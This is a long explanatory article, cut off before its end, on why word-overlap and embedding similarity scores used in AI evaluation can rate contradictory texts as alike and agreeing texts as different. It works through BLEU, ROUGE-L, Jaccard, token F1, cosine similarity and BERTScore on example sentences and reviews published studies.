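# Text similarity scores mistaken for agreement in AI evaluation

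## What it means for two texts to agree

A text similarity score is a number that expresses how alike two texts are. Evaluators of AI systems use these scores because language models, the programs behind chatbots, answer in free text, and there is often too much of it to read. The evaluator usually compares a candidate, the text under test, with a reference, the text taken as the standard. Some scores, such as BLEU, ROUGE and Jaccard, count the words the two texts share. Others, such as cosine similarity, compare lists of numbers that a trained model computes from each text. But evaluators usually want to know whether the two texts agree, and a similarity score can be high for texts that contradict each other and low for texts that say the same thing.

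Three sentences show the problem:

- R: "The model should not be released because the safety tests failed."
- A: "The model should be released because the safety tests failed."
- B: "It did not pass its evaluations so deployment must wait."

R is the reference text. It contains every word of A and only one word that A lacks, "not", but anyone acting on A would do the opposite of what R recommends. R and A are a reversed pair, meaning two texts that share nearly all their words but reach opposite conclusions. B reaches the same conclusion as R, though "not" is the only word they share. For a release decision, a method that rates A as closer to R than B is ranks the two texts in the wrong order.

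### Relations that pass for agreement

Shared wording is the easiest relation to measure. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" use exactly the same words but describe different events. Shared topic is a looser relation. "The safety tests took three days" is on the same topic as R but takes no side on the release.

Semantic similarity means closeness in meaning, and it comes in degrees. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) describes a yearly competition for systems that score the similarity of sentence pairs. Human raters scored the pairs on a scale from 0 to 5. A 5 means that the sentences mean the same thing, as with a bird bathing in the sink and a "birdie" washing itself in the water basin. A pair that shares only a topic gets 1. A pair that shares some details gets 2, as with birds flying out of the nest in groups and birds flying into it together. The scale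 has no level for contradiction, so the score of two opposed sentences depends on the details they share. The paper also separates similarity from relatedness. Contradictory material can score high on relatedness. For example, "night" and "day" are closely related but not very similar.

Even similarity can depend on which aspect of the texts the rater considers. *C-STS* (2023) asked raters how similar two sentences are under a stated condition, such as the number of people in them. R and A are identical under the condition "test results" but opposite under "recommendation".

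*SemEval-2014 Task 1* (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014) defines three relations between sentences. One sentence entails a second if the second cannot be false when the first is true, and contradicts it if the second is false whenever the first is true. The pair is neutral if the truth of the first leaves the truth of the second open. Researchers call the task of assigning these labels natural language inference, or NLI. For example, "Two teams are competing in a football match" entails "Two groups of people are playing football". Entailment can hold in only one direction, since a running dog is a moving animal but the reverse need not be true. Contradiction holds in both directions, because if two sentences cannot both be true, the truth of either one makes the other false.

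A contradiction also needs a common subject. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a boat that sank in the Pacific Ocean and a boat that sank in the Atlantic Ocean. The two sentences contradict each other if they report the same sinking, and otherwise they are neutral. But if every pair were assumed to describe the same event, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court would contradict one about somebody's lunch. Bowman and colleagues reduced the problem by having people write every sentence as a caption for one particular photo. Outside such a set-up, the text may not show whether two sentences are about the same thing. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares a claim that Sabbir Khan made his debut as a director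 in 2001 with a sentence in which an unnamed "he" made his in 2009. It labels the pair "ambiguous", a fourth option beside the usual three. R and A have the same problem, because they contradict each other only if "the model" is the same model at the same time.

Answer equivalence holds when two texts give the same answer to the same question, whatever their wording or length. It is defined only relative to a question. On their own, the city names "Paris" and "Madrid" do not conflict. They conflict as answers to "What is the capital of France?", but both are correct answers to "Name a European capital". *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) uses the question about France to show how similarity differs from factual agreement.

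Agreement in this plain sense is symmetric. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) defines a one-way version for grading. A candidate can replace the reference if it keeps all the relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous, given the question and the passage that contains the answer. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" because the question asked what types of teachers were retiring. "Rain" cannot replace "infrequent rain" as a description of the weather in Southern California. If the question is whether the model should be released, R and B can each replace the other. If the question is which tests the model failed, R can replace B, but B cannot replace R because B omits the word "safety" before "evaluations".

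Stance is the position a text takes on a stated target, such as a policy, a product or a claim. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the labels as favor, against and none. In one of its examples, a tweet calling climate change the world's biggest terror threat counts as favoring the target "Climate Change is the real concern". Two texts have the same stance if they take the same side on the same target. Tone is a poor guide to stance. For example, "The policy is harsh but necessary" is negative in tone but supportive in stance (*Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, 2025).

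When texts come from people, a property close to stance matters. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) call two texts preferentially similar to the extent that someone who holds the view in one would endorse the other. Their example is a statement that something "should be legal" because religion has no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" produces a near copy that the statement's author would reject. The same person would accept a sentence about keeping legislation secular, even though its wording is quite different. The three statements relate to one another much as R, A and B do.

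The conclusion of a text is the final answer or verdict it reaches, as distinct from its reasons. It can be a number or a diagnosis as well as a position for or against something. "The model should not be released because the servers cannot carry the load" has the same conclusion as R for a different reason. If the safety tests turned out to be faulty, R's conclusion would need to be reconsidered, but the argument about servers would be unaffected. R and A give the same reason but reach opposite conclusions.

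Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues (2025), in *From Argumentation to Deliberation*, object to using a single for-or-against label. In their example about banning animal hunting, one arguer supports hunting for food and the other opposes it, but both oppose trophy hunting and want sustainability. A single label would hide the shared views on which they could reach agreement.

| Relation | Symmetric? | Needs a question or target first? | R and A | R and B |
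|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | Yes | No | All but one word | One word |
| Shared topic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Semantic similarity | Yes | Only if the rating is conditional | Depends on the scale | Fairly high |
| Entailment | No, though contradiction is | No, but needs a common subject | Contradiction | Neutral, on a strict reading |
| Answer equivalence | Yes; the grading version is one-way | Yes | No | Yes |
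| Same stance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same conclusion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

For the last three rows, the question is "Should the model be released?" The entailment label for R and B may look odd. On a strict reading, neither sentence guarantees the other, because B doesn't specify which evaluations the model failed, and "must wait" suggests a later deployment, which R doesn't mention. The people who wrote them would still vote the same way today.

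### Similarity and agreement as human judgements

People distinguish similarity from agreement when they rate texts themselves, so the gap between the two is not just a product of crude software. In *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*, Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014) published SICK, a dataset of about 10,000 English sentence pairs rated for both. Ten people judged each pair. The average of their ratings on a 5-point scale is the pair's relatedness score, and a majority vote decided whether the pair was labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral.

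Marelli and colleagues began with captions of photos and short videos and rewrote them in controlled ways. From "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" they made one version with a similar meaning, one with "not" in it, and one with the words rearranged so that the fish hunts the turtle. They then paired the versions with the originals and added some unrelated pairs, so the dataset has many pairs of sentences that share words but differ in what they assert. The counts below combine the two halves of the dataset, which they reported separately.

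| Relatedness score | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 922 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 118 | 1,253 | 2 |
| 3–4 | 994 | 2,742 | 136 |
| 4–5 | 312 | 678 | 2,682 |
| All pairs | 1,424 | 5,595 | 2,821 |
| Approximate mean | 3.6 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The means are estimates that assume every pair scored at the middle of its band. The exact mean for the contradictory pairs must lie between 3.1 and 4.1. By these estimates, raters found contradictory sentences more related than neutral ones on average, and no contradictory pair fell in the lowest band. If agreement means entailment, an evaluator who counted every pair in the top band as agreement would be wrong about 27% of the time, and 312 of those errors would be contradictions.

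A simple measure of word overlap also predicted relatedness better than entailment. It had a correlation of 0.63 with the relatedness scores, but it got only 56.2% of the entailment labels right, slightly less than the 56.7% from always answering "neutral".

The way Marelli and colleagues built SICK probably makes its contradictory sentences more closely related. They created many of the contradictions by adding a negative word to an existing sentence, and one team in the 2014 competition found that it could detect 86.4% of the contradictory pairs just by looking for such words. People who contradict each other in ordinary writing seldom use such similar wording. SICK is therefore good evidence about pairs like R and A, but weaker evidence about how related contradictory texts are in general.

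Some of the labels are also doubtful. *MonaLog* (2019) describes a hand-corrected portion of 3,016 pairs, of which 409 received new labels. The correctors looked for kinds of pairs they suspected were mislabeled, so the error rate across the whole dataset may be lower. *NeuralLog* (2021) notes that SICK labels a man folding a tortilla and a man unfolding one as neutral, but a man playing a guitar and a man not playing one as a contradiction. Either label is reasonable for either pair, depending on whether both sentences describe the same man. Such corrections move pairs between columns of the table but don't change their relatedness scores.

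People do not fully agree on whether two texts agree. Among the pairs in Bowman and colleagues' caption corpus that five annotators labeled, all five chose the same label for 58%. Agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for contradiction and 0.60 for neutral. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that even people with mathematical training could disagree over the word "resemble" when labeling sentences from research abstracts. If some axioms resemble those of a certain structure, one reader takes them to be nearly the same axioms, while another infers that they must be different.

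The meaning of "similar" varies too. *MindCopilot* (2026), a paper on people writing together with language models, includes instructions for a model that scores semantic similarity from 0 to 10. The model should give contradictory sentences 0 to 2, and sentences that make different claims about the same topic 3 to 5. Under those instructions, A scores lower than a sentence that only shares R's topic, which reverses the average order in SICK. A reader therefore learns little from a similarity score of 0.8 without knowing how its makers wanted contradictions to count.

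### What an evaluator has to decide first

The problem arises in several kinds of work:

- Someone grading a model's answers needs to know whether each one gives what the reference gives.
- A developer who has tried to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a model needs to know whether its outputs still convey that knowledge.
- A developer who rewards a model during training for matching a reference needs the reward to go to the right content, because the model will learn to produce whatever earns it.
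- Researchers comparing several models, or the people in a public consultation, need to know which of them hold the same view.

These tasks need different kinds of agreement. Grading usually needs the one-way form of answer equivalence, since an answer that improves on the reference deserves full credit. A test for removed knowledge should check whether the output conveys the fact, in any wording. In a consultation, knowing that two responses take the same stance may be enough to count supporters, but anyone drafting a compromise also needs to know the reasons behind each stance.

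The evaluator then has to write down the question precisely enough that two readers would apply it the same way. R and B agree on the answer to "Should the model be released now?", but B hints at a yes to "Should the model ever be released?" and R doesn't answer it.

Some texts are neutral, such as a refusal or a reply that lists considerations without reaching a conclusion. Raters for *C-STS* could tick a box if the condition did not apply to one of the sentences, which keeps such pairs separate from the low scores. Plenz and colleagues give formulas for two ways of treating neutral texts. One counts two neutral texts as agreeing, and the other counts a pair as neither agreeing nor disagreeing if either text is neutral. The choice can decide the result. Suppose that of 100 pairs of replies, 60 consist of two neutral replies, 20 take the same side and 20 take opposite sides. Agreement is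 80% if the neutral pairs count as agreeing, 20% if they don't but stay in the total, and 50% if the evaluator leaves them out.

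## How word-overlap scores are computed and what they miss

Once an evaluator has settled the question, a person or a program has to answer it for every pair of texts, and there may be thousands. Jaccard, token F1, ROUGE-L and BLEU are four word-overlap scores common in AI evaluation. All four scores are far higher for A, which contradicts R, than for B, which agrees with R.

### The four calculations

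The calculations below ignore capitalization and punctuation. R then has 11 words, 10 of them distinct because "the" occurs twice. A has 10 words, 9 of them distinct, and B has 10, all distinct.

Jaccard treats each text as a set of words, without order or repetition. It divides the number of words that occur in both sets by the number that occur in at least one:

Jaccard = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

R and A use 10 distinct words between them and share 9, so their score is 9/10 = 0.90. R and B use 19 distinct words and share only "not", so their score is 1/19 ≈ 0.05.

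Token F1 counts repeated words too (a token is a unit into which a program splits text, here a word). Precision is the share of the candidate's words that match a word in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that the candidate matches. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A has a precision of 10/10 and a recall of 10/11, so its F1 is 0.95. B has a precision of 1/10 and a recall of 1/11, so its F1 is 0.10.

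ROUGE-L uses the same formula but counts only the words in the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the candidate's length gives precision, and dividing it by the reference's length gives recall. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, takes "police killed the gunman" as a reference. The candidate "police kill the gunman" matches three words in order and scores 0.75, while "the gunman kill police" matches only two and scores 0.5. Lin concludes from this that ROUGE-L can work reliably on single sentences. It penalises swapping the killer and the victim, but deleting "not" leaves the order of the other words unchanged. The longest common subsequence of R and A is the whole of A, so A again scores 0.95. B again scores 0.10.

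BLEU looks at n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four words, it takes the fraction of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, show why the matches need a limit. The candidate "the the the the the the the" would have a perfect one-word precision against "The cat is on the mat". They therefore clip the count, so that a word earns credit only as often as it occurs in the reference, and the precision falls to 2/7. With p₁ to p₄ for the four clipped precisions, c for the candidate's length and r for the reference's, the formula is:

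BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

The fourth root of the product is a geometric mean, and BP is a brevity penalty for candidates shorter than the reference. A compares with R as follows.

| Words in the n-gram | n-grams in A | Also in R | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 0.57 |

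The only two-word run in A that is not in R is "should be", because R has "should not be". The geometric mean of A's four precisions is 0.786. Multiplying it by the brevity penalty, e^(1 − 11/10) = 0.905, gives a BLEU score of 0.71. B shares no two-word run with R, so p₂ is 0, which makes the geometric mean and the BLEU score 0. Some programs add a small amount to zero counts, which would raise B's score slightly.

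### Why the contradiction scores highest

Two more candidates help separate the causes. C is R with "because" changed to "since". D is R followed by a second sentence: "We suggest another review once our engineers have fixed these problems."

| Candidate | Same conclusion as R? | Jaccard | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: R without "not" | No | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
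| B: reworded throughout | Yes | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C: "since" for "because" | Yes | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| D: R and a second sentence | Yes | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.46 |

A is the only candidate that contradicts R, and it has the highest score in every column. A stricter cut-off would not help, because A passes any cut-off that C passes.

The scores are like this because every word counts equally. Removing "not" lowers the score about as much as removing "the". Replacing "because" with "since" lowers it slightly more, because the candidate then lacks a word in R and also contains one that isn't in R. Numbers and names get no special weight either. If the reference is "The dose is 5 mg per day", changing 5 to 50 gives a token F1 of 0.86, the same as changing "is" to "was".

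Weighting the words differently can make the problem worse. Lin tried removing stopwords, very common words that reveal little about a text's topic, and found that the scores usually correlated better with human judgements of summaries. But many standard stopword lists include "not". With such a list, R and A become the same string, and every score is 1. Giving rarer words more weight would help with names and many numbers, but it would make "not" count for even less, because "not" is one of the most common words in English.

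B shows the opposite error, a low score for a text that agrees. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives a milder example. "It is freezing today" shares only "is" and "today" with "The weather is cold today", so ROUGE-L is 0.44. Longer texts leave more room for different wording. *WILSON* (2026), which evaluates written diagnoses generated from pathology slides, notes that when a long caption is scored against a single reference, BLEU approaches zero unless the caption closely mirrors the reference's wording. The paper therefore treats BLEU as a measure of "lexical mimicry rather than diagnostic correctness".

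The two errors need different remedies. An evaluator can reduce the second error by collecting several references with different wording, or by counting synonyms as matches, as a related score called METEOR does. Neither step corrects A's score. With several references, Lin's method keeps the candidate's best score against any of them, so A would still get at least 0.95 however many good paraphrases of R the evaluator added.

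D contains every word of R in order, but it scores low because half of its words are extra, which makes its precision only 0.5. Lin's full formula for ROUGE-L lets users set how much recall counts relative to precision, and the summarisation competitions that Lin describes set it so high that only recall counted. With that setting, D scores 1 and A scores 0.91, which puts them in the right order, but a long text that included A and R side by side would also score 1. Recall alone is a reasonable measure when all candidates are about the same length, as in those competitions, which set a word count for summaries, but a chatbot's answers can run from one word to several pages. A reader who sees only "ROUGE-L" in a results table can't tell which version produced the number, and *Summarizing Speech* (2025) adds that programming errors in ROUGE software have led to incorrect evaluations.

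BLEU works poorly on very short texts. A three-word answer contains no four-word runs, so without some adjustment it scores zero even if it matches the reference exactly. *YESciEval* (2025), a paper on scientific question answering, reports low BLEU scores for this reason. Papineni and colleagues knew that the geometric mean is harsh when one of the precisions is zero, but they expected this to be extremely rare in test sets of a reasonable size. They were computing one score for a whole set of sentences, and a zero precision is more likely when each answer is scored separately.

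### What the scores were built and tested for

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to show developers quickly whether a change to a translation system had made it better or worse. Human evaluation took weeks or months, and developers needed to weed out bad ideas daily. BLEU adds up the matches over all the sentences in a test set before computing the precisions, and Papineni and colleagues warned that scores for individual sentences would often differ from human judgement. For example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses credit if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They expected such accidents to cancel out when every system was scored against the same references.

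The original test of BLEU compared three translation programs and two human translators working from Chinese into English. BLEU ranked the five in the same order as the human raters did. Its correlation with human ratings, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, was 0.99 for ten native speakers of English and 0.96 for ten native speakers of Chinese. Each correlation rests on only five data points. The English speakers rated only how readable and fluent the translations were, so they could have given full marks to a fluent translation that reversed the meaning of the Chinese.

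The same experiment shows that a BLEU score means little on its own. The better human translator scored 0.26 against two reference translations and 0.35 against four, so A's 0.71 would look excellent by comparison.

Lin built ROUGE for summaries and tested it on three years of results from the Document Understanding Conference, a series of summarisation competitions. Human judges had estimated how much of the content of a human-written summary each system's summary covered. For 100-word summaries of single documents, the correlation between the systems' average ROUGE-L and their average human score was 0.83 in 2001 and 0.99 in 2002, using one reference. The correlation was weaker for 100-word summaries of several documents at once, between 0.49 and 0.62. Later work has not settled which version of ROUGE is best. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) cites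 one study in which ROUGE-1, which counts single words, did worst and another, on different data, in which it did best.

Averages of this kind can look good even if a score fails to detect contradictions. If a system drops a "not" in one text out of a hundred, its average and the correlation hardly change, even though that text may be the one that matters.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn raised a different objection in 2006, when BLEU had become the standard measure of progress in translation. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* showed that many different sentences can get the same score. If a candidate is cut wherever two neighbouring words do not match a pair in the reference, the pieces can go in any order without reducing the number of matches. A candidate of k words with b matching pairs has k − b pieces, which can be arranged in (k − b)! ways. One real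 translation, with 18 words and punctuation marks and 10 matching pairs, could be arranged in 40,320 ways. For some translations the number was above 10⁷³. Candidate A has two pieces, and swapping them gives "be released because the safety tests failed the model should", which gets the same BLEU score of 0.71.

The rearrangement argument is somewhat weaker now. As Callison-Burch and colleagues point out, the number of possible orders shrinks as a candidate gets closer to the reference, and current language models rarely produce scrambled sentences. Their point about substitution still applies to fluent text. A word that matches nothing in the reference can be replaced by any other such word without changing the score. In their example, "when" and "taken" could be replaced with "black" and "helicopters".

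They also found that in a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, human judges ranked one entry first out of seven and BLEU ranked it sixth. The entry was unusual because English speakers had chosen among machine-translated phrases and edited the result. BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning each entry kept, and 87% when this entry was excluded. In one example of the problem, the reference translation had Iran announcing that its minister, Kharazi, "would boycott" a conference. The entry the judges preferred had "will not attend". Another system's version left out the boycott but matched about as many n-grams and more single words.

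Callison-Burch and colleagues thought BLEU was still suitable for tracking broad changes to one system and for comparing systems that work in similar ways. They advised against using it to compare very different systems or to look for improvements that occur infrequently in a test set. Correcting a dropped "not" is one such infrequent improvement.

In 2018, Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* collected 284 correlations between BLEU scores and human judgments from 34 papers. Reiter called a correlation of 0.85 or more high and one between 0.70 and 0.85 medium, borrowing thresholds that medical researchers use to decide when a test result can stand in for a patient's health. Correlations mostly reached those levels only when BLEU was used to compare whole translation systems. They were poor for individual translated texts and for systems that generate other kinds of text.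 Even for translation systems they varied a great deal. In an annual competition on news translation, the correlation for German to English was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013, and for English to German it was −0.43 in 2009. Reiter concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU as a quick check during the development of translation systems, but not for other tasks, for judging individual texts, or as the main evidence for a scientific claim.

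Overlap scores did correlate with human grades in a recent benchmark, even for individual texts on a task far from translation. *BenGER* (2026), which tests legal reasoning in German law, compared the scores with the grades that reviewers gave 45 written solutions without knowing who or what had written them. The correlation was 0.70 for BLEU, which just reaches Reiter's medium level, and 0.68 for ROUGE. This is probably because a good solution to a legal problem has to go through the same rules and terms as the reference, so a weak solution also uses fewer of the expected words. But a correlation of 0.70 leaves about half of the variation in grades unexplained, and it doesn't show how overlap metrics would score a solution that goes through all the right rules and then finds for the wrong party.

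### How widely people still use them

Overlap scores remain common even though better-informed alternatives exist. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025. Among papers that dealt only with translation, 87.4% used BLEU. Newer measures usually appeared alongside BLEU and ROUGE rather than replacing them, a habit the review calls "metric inertia". This is partly because older datasets supply only one reference text for each item, and overlap is a fast way to compare a candidate with it. Reviews of particular fields also found overlap scores to be common. *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025) counted ROUGE in 74 of 113 studies and BLEU in 60. *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Generative Language Modelling for Low-Resource Languages*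 (2025) found BLEU in 61% of the papers it covered.

Few papers explain what they think the scores measure. Yang and colleagues had people read 50 of the papers closely and look for a statement of what quality each metric stood for. They found one for 12% of the uses of BLEU and 11% of those of ROUGE. The stated qualities varied between papers. BLEU stood for coherence in one, relevance in another and retention of content in a third.

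Some papers use similarity scores for a stated purpose close to measuring agreement. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) uses BLEU, ROUGE and an embedding-based score to assess the "semantic consistency" of peer reviews written by language models with reviews written by people. It sensibly includes the scores between pairs of human reviews as a baseline, to show how much two people's wording overlaps. But two reviews of the same paper will share its technical terms even if one recommends accepting it and the other recommends rejecting it. A review that copies the reference's vocabulary but argues for the opposite conclusion would get high BLEU and ROUGE scores, while one that says "inadequate" where the reference has "insufficient" would get no credit for the word. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), on the same task, recognises this problem and therefore keeps BLEU and ROUGE as secondary indicators.

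*LLMs to Support a Domain Specific Knowledge Assistant* (2025) chooses ROUGE-L on the grounds that it is designed to evaluate semantic similarity regardless of word order. In fact, ROUGE-L depends on word order and matches words without regard to their meaning. Yet the same paper rejects ROUGE-L and BLEU for multiple-choice questions, for two good reasons that also apply to free-text answers. The correct option, "All of the above", may share no words with the source text, and wrong options may score well because the question-writer made them resemble the right one.

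*Beyond BLEU* (Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues, 2025) compared word-overlap scores with expert ratings of answers to questions about plants and found that high-scoring answers could still contain critical factual errors or omissions. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026) reviews several studies of software descriptions written by language models in which BLEU and ROUGE matched human preferences only weakly, although in one of them higher BLEU scores did go with higher human ratings. *NLG Evaluation* (Reiter, 2026) adds that if a model can write better than the person who wrote the reference, closeness to the reference is no longer a sign of quality. This objection did not apply in 2002. Some researchers also use a ROUGE cut-off to label answers as hallucinations, and some developers use BLEU or ROUGE as a reward in training.

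### Where overlap is the right measure

Overlap scores measure shared wording, which is sometimes what the evaluator wants to know. If the question is whether someone copied R to make A or B, the scores of 0.95 for A and 0.10 for B are good answers. Long shared runs are better evidence of copying than single words, since any two English texts share words like "the". A and R share a run of seven words, from "be released" to "failed". A test for whether a model reproduces passages from its training data can use the length of such runs directly.

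Overlap also works when there is only one acceptable way to write the output. *PRvL* (2025) tests models that remove personal information from documents. The rest of the document should stay unchanged, so the paper uses ROUGE and BLEU to compare the output with a correctly redacted version. It uses other measures to check whether the personal details are gone, which is sensible because a name left in place may lower the overlap by only one word in a long text. For strings with a fixed format, such as a date or a product code, exact comparison is usually better than partial overlap, because a code with one wrong digit is wrong. Oliva and colleagues describe a similar finding for generated computer code, where exact matching and counting the edits needed to turn one text into the other both followed human judgement more closely than BLEU or ROUGE did.

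Jaccard can measure agreement if the sets contain decisions instead of words. Suppose two models each review ten proposed releases. The first rejects numbers 1, 4 and 7, and the second rejects 1, 4 and 9. Both rejected two of the four releases that either rejected, so the Jaccard score is 0.50. Rewording a report doesn't affect the score if the decisions stay the same, but dropping a "not" that reverses a decision does. The evaluator still has to choose which decisions go into the sets. The same two models both approved six of the eight releases that either approved, so their Jaccard score for approvals is 0.75.

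## How embedding scores are computed and why opposites score alike

Word-overlap scores give B almost no credit for agreeing with R in different words. Embedding scores can correct this. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, or to a word within it, and two texts can have similar embeddings without sharing a word. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses the reference "people like foreign cars" as an example. BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference. An embedding model can match "consumers" with "people" and "imported" with "foreign". But it may match "legal" with "illegal" almost as well, so a reversed pair such as R and A still tends to score high.

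### From text to score

Cosine similarity treats each embedding as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows. For embeddings u and v, the formula is:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The top line is the dot product, found by multiplying each number in u by the number in the same position in v and adding the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles, and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions. It depends only on direction. *Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025) notes that the length of an embedding can also carry information, such as how informative a word is, and that cosine discards it.

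To get one embedding for a whole text, a program splits the text into tokens, and a language model computes an embedding for each token that depends on the words around it. The program then combines these embeddings, often by averaging them, which is called mean pooling. In an average over eleven words, one "not" has little effect unless the other words' embeddings also reflect the negation.

Developers who want a model for comparing texts usually train it further on matched pairs, such as a question and a passage that answers it. You gives a common formula for the quantity that this training reduces:

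loss = −log [ exp(cos(u, v)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(cos(u, vᵢ)/τ) ]

Here u and v are a matched pair, the sum runs over v and other texts, and τ controls how strongly differences in cosine affect the loss. The loss falls when u moves closer to v and further from the others. What counts as similar therefore depends on which pairs the developer chose.

BERTScore compares token embeddings directly, without averaging them first. For each token in the reference, it finds the token in the candidate with the highest cosine. The average of these best matches is recall. Precision is the same calculation in the other direction, starting from the candidate's tokens, and F1 combines the two as in the previous section. With x for the reference's tokens and y for the candidate's, the formulas are:

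recall = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

precision = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Suppose, for illustration, that every word shared by R and A matches its counterpart with a cosine of 0.95, slightly below 1 because the surrounding words differ, and that the best match for "not" is only 0.60. Precision is then 0.95, recall is (10 × 0.95 + 0.60)/11 = 0.92, and F1 is 0.93. Even if the best match for "not" had a cosine of 0, F1 would be 0.90. For B to score higher than A, nearly all of its words would have to match different words in R with a cosine above 0.9.

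Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that gives rare words more weight. The weight of a word is −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it, so a word found in one sentence out of a hundred has a weight of 4.6, and a word found in one out of ten has a weight of 2.3. As with overlap scores, this makes the score more sensitive to a changed name but less sensitive to an added or missing "not", because "not" is a common word.

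BERTScore improved on BLEU in most of the tests that Zhang and colleagues ran. They compared each translation system's average score with its human rating, using systems from a 2018 competition. For translation from German into English, the correlation was 0.999 for BERTScore and 0.971 for BLEU. For Turkish into English, it was 0.499 for BERTScore and 0.657 for BLEU, but that comparison had only five systems. They also found BERTScore more robust than earlier measures on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words but do not always mean the same thing. Token embeddings depend on context, so a change in word order can alter them even when the word counts stay the same. Similarly, "released" could have quite different embeddings in R and in A, depending on what the model learned in training.

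### Why opposites end up close together

Language models commonly learn by predicting words, such as a word hidden from a sentence. "Accept" and "reject" both fit in "The committee voted to ___ the proposal". Words with opposite meanings often fit the same contexts, so training on contexts favors similar embeddings for them. But the model has to distinguish them in sentences like "They hated the proposal and voted to ___ it", where the context makes "reject" much more likely. The embeddings should therefore retain some information about the difference, but it may occupy only a few of the many directions in which embeddings can vary.

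Training on matched pairs can add to the problem. Someone who searches for "Should the voting age be lowered?" wants to find both sides of the debate. Training a model to match questions with relevant passages therefore moves the embeddings of both sides closer to the question's, and so closer to each other. Blair and colleagues point out that the standard tests of embedding models also reward placing texts together when they discuss the same topic or answer a similar query. Training on human similarity ratings would not necessarily help, because the people who rated sentence pairs for the SICK dataset scored contradictory sentences as fairly closely related. Some developers do train models to push contradictory sentences apart. The SimCSE method, for example, does this while treating entailed sentences as matches.

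There is also an argument that no amount of training could make a high cosine mean contradiction. Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, make it about the task of searching a large collection for passages that contradict a given statement. They use three sentences:

- "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010."
- "In 2010, the town's population was 1,200."
- "The town had 1,400 residents in 2010."

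The sentence with 1,400 contradicts both of the others, so it would need a high cosine with each. But two arrows that both lie close to a third also lie fairly close to each other. The two sentences with 1,200 would then have a high cosine too, and would count as contradicting each other although they mean the same thing. If the sentence with 1,400 had a cosine of 0.95 with each of the others, it would be about 18 degrees from each. The two sentences with 1,200 could then be at most about 36 degrees apart, so their cosine would be at least 0.80.

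A high cosine could still be a sign of agreement on a single question, because two texts that give the same answer as a third also give the same answer as each other. A model could in principle place the two sentences with 1,200 together and the one with 1,400 far away. A cosine near −1 could then mark contradiction if the question had only two possible answers, since these could point in opposite directions. With more answers, this no longer works. Populations of 1,200, 1,300 and 1,400 all contradict one another, but three arrows cannot all point in opposite directions. The average cosine between pairs of n arrows can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three answers and −0.1 for eleven, so with many possible answers, contradictory texts would score much like unrelated ones.

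### Setting stance against wording

Blair and colleagues tested how well cosine predicts which statements a person will endorse. Their data come from 11 public consultations and surveys with 1,462 participants, who wrote their own views and then voted on or rated other statements. On two of the platforms, Remesh and Polis, participants voted to agree or disagree, and Polis also let them pass. Blair and colleagues paired each participant's text with every statement that participant had voted on, then sorted the pairs into fifths by cosine. For all four embedding models they tried, approval rose with each fifth and was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the most similar fifth than in the least similar.

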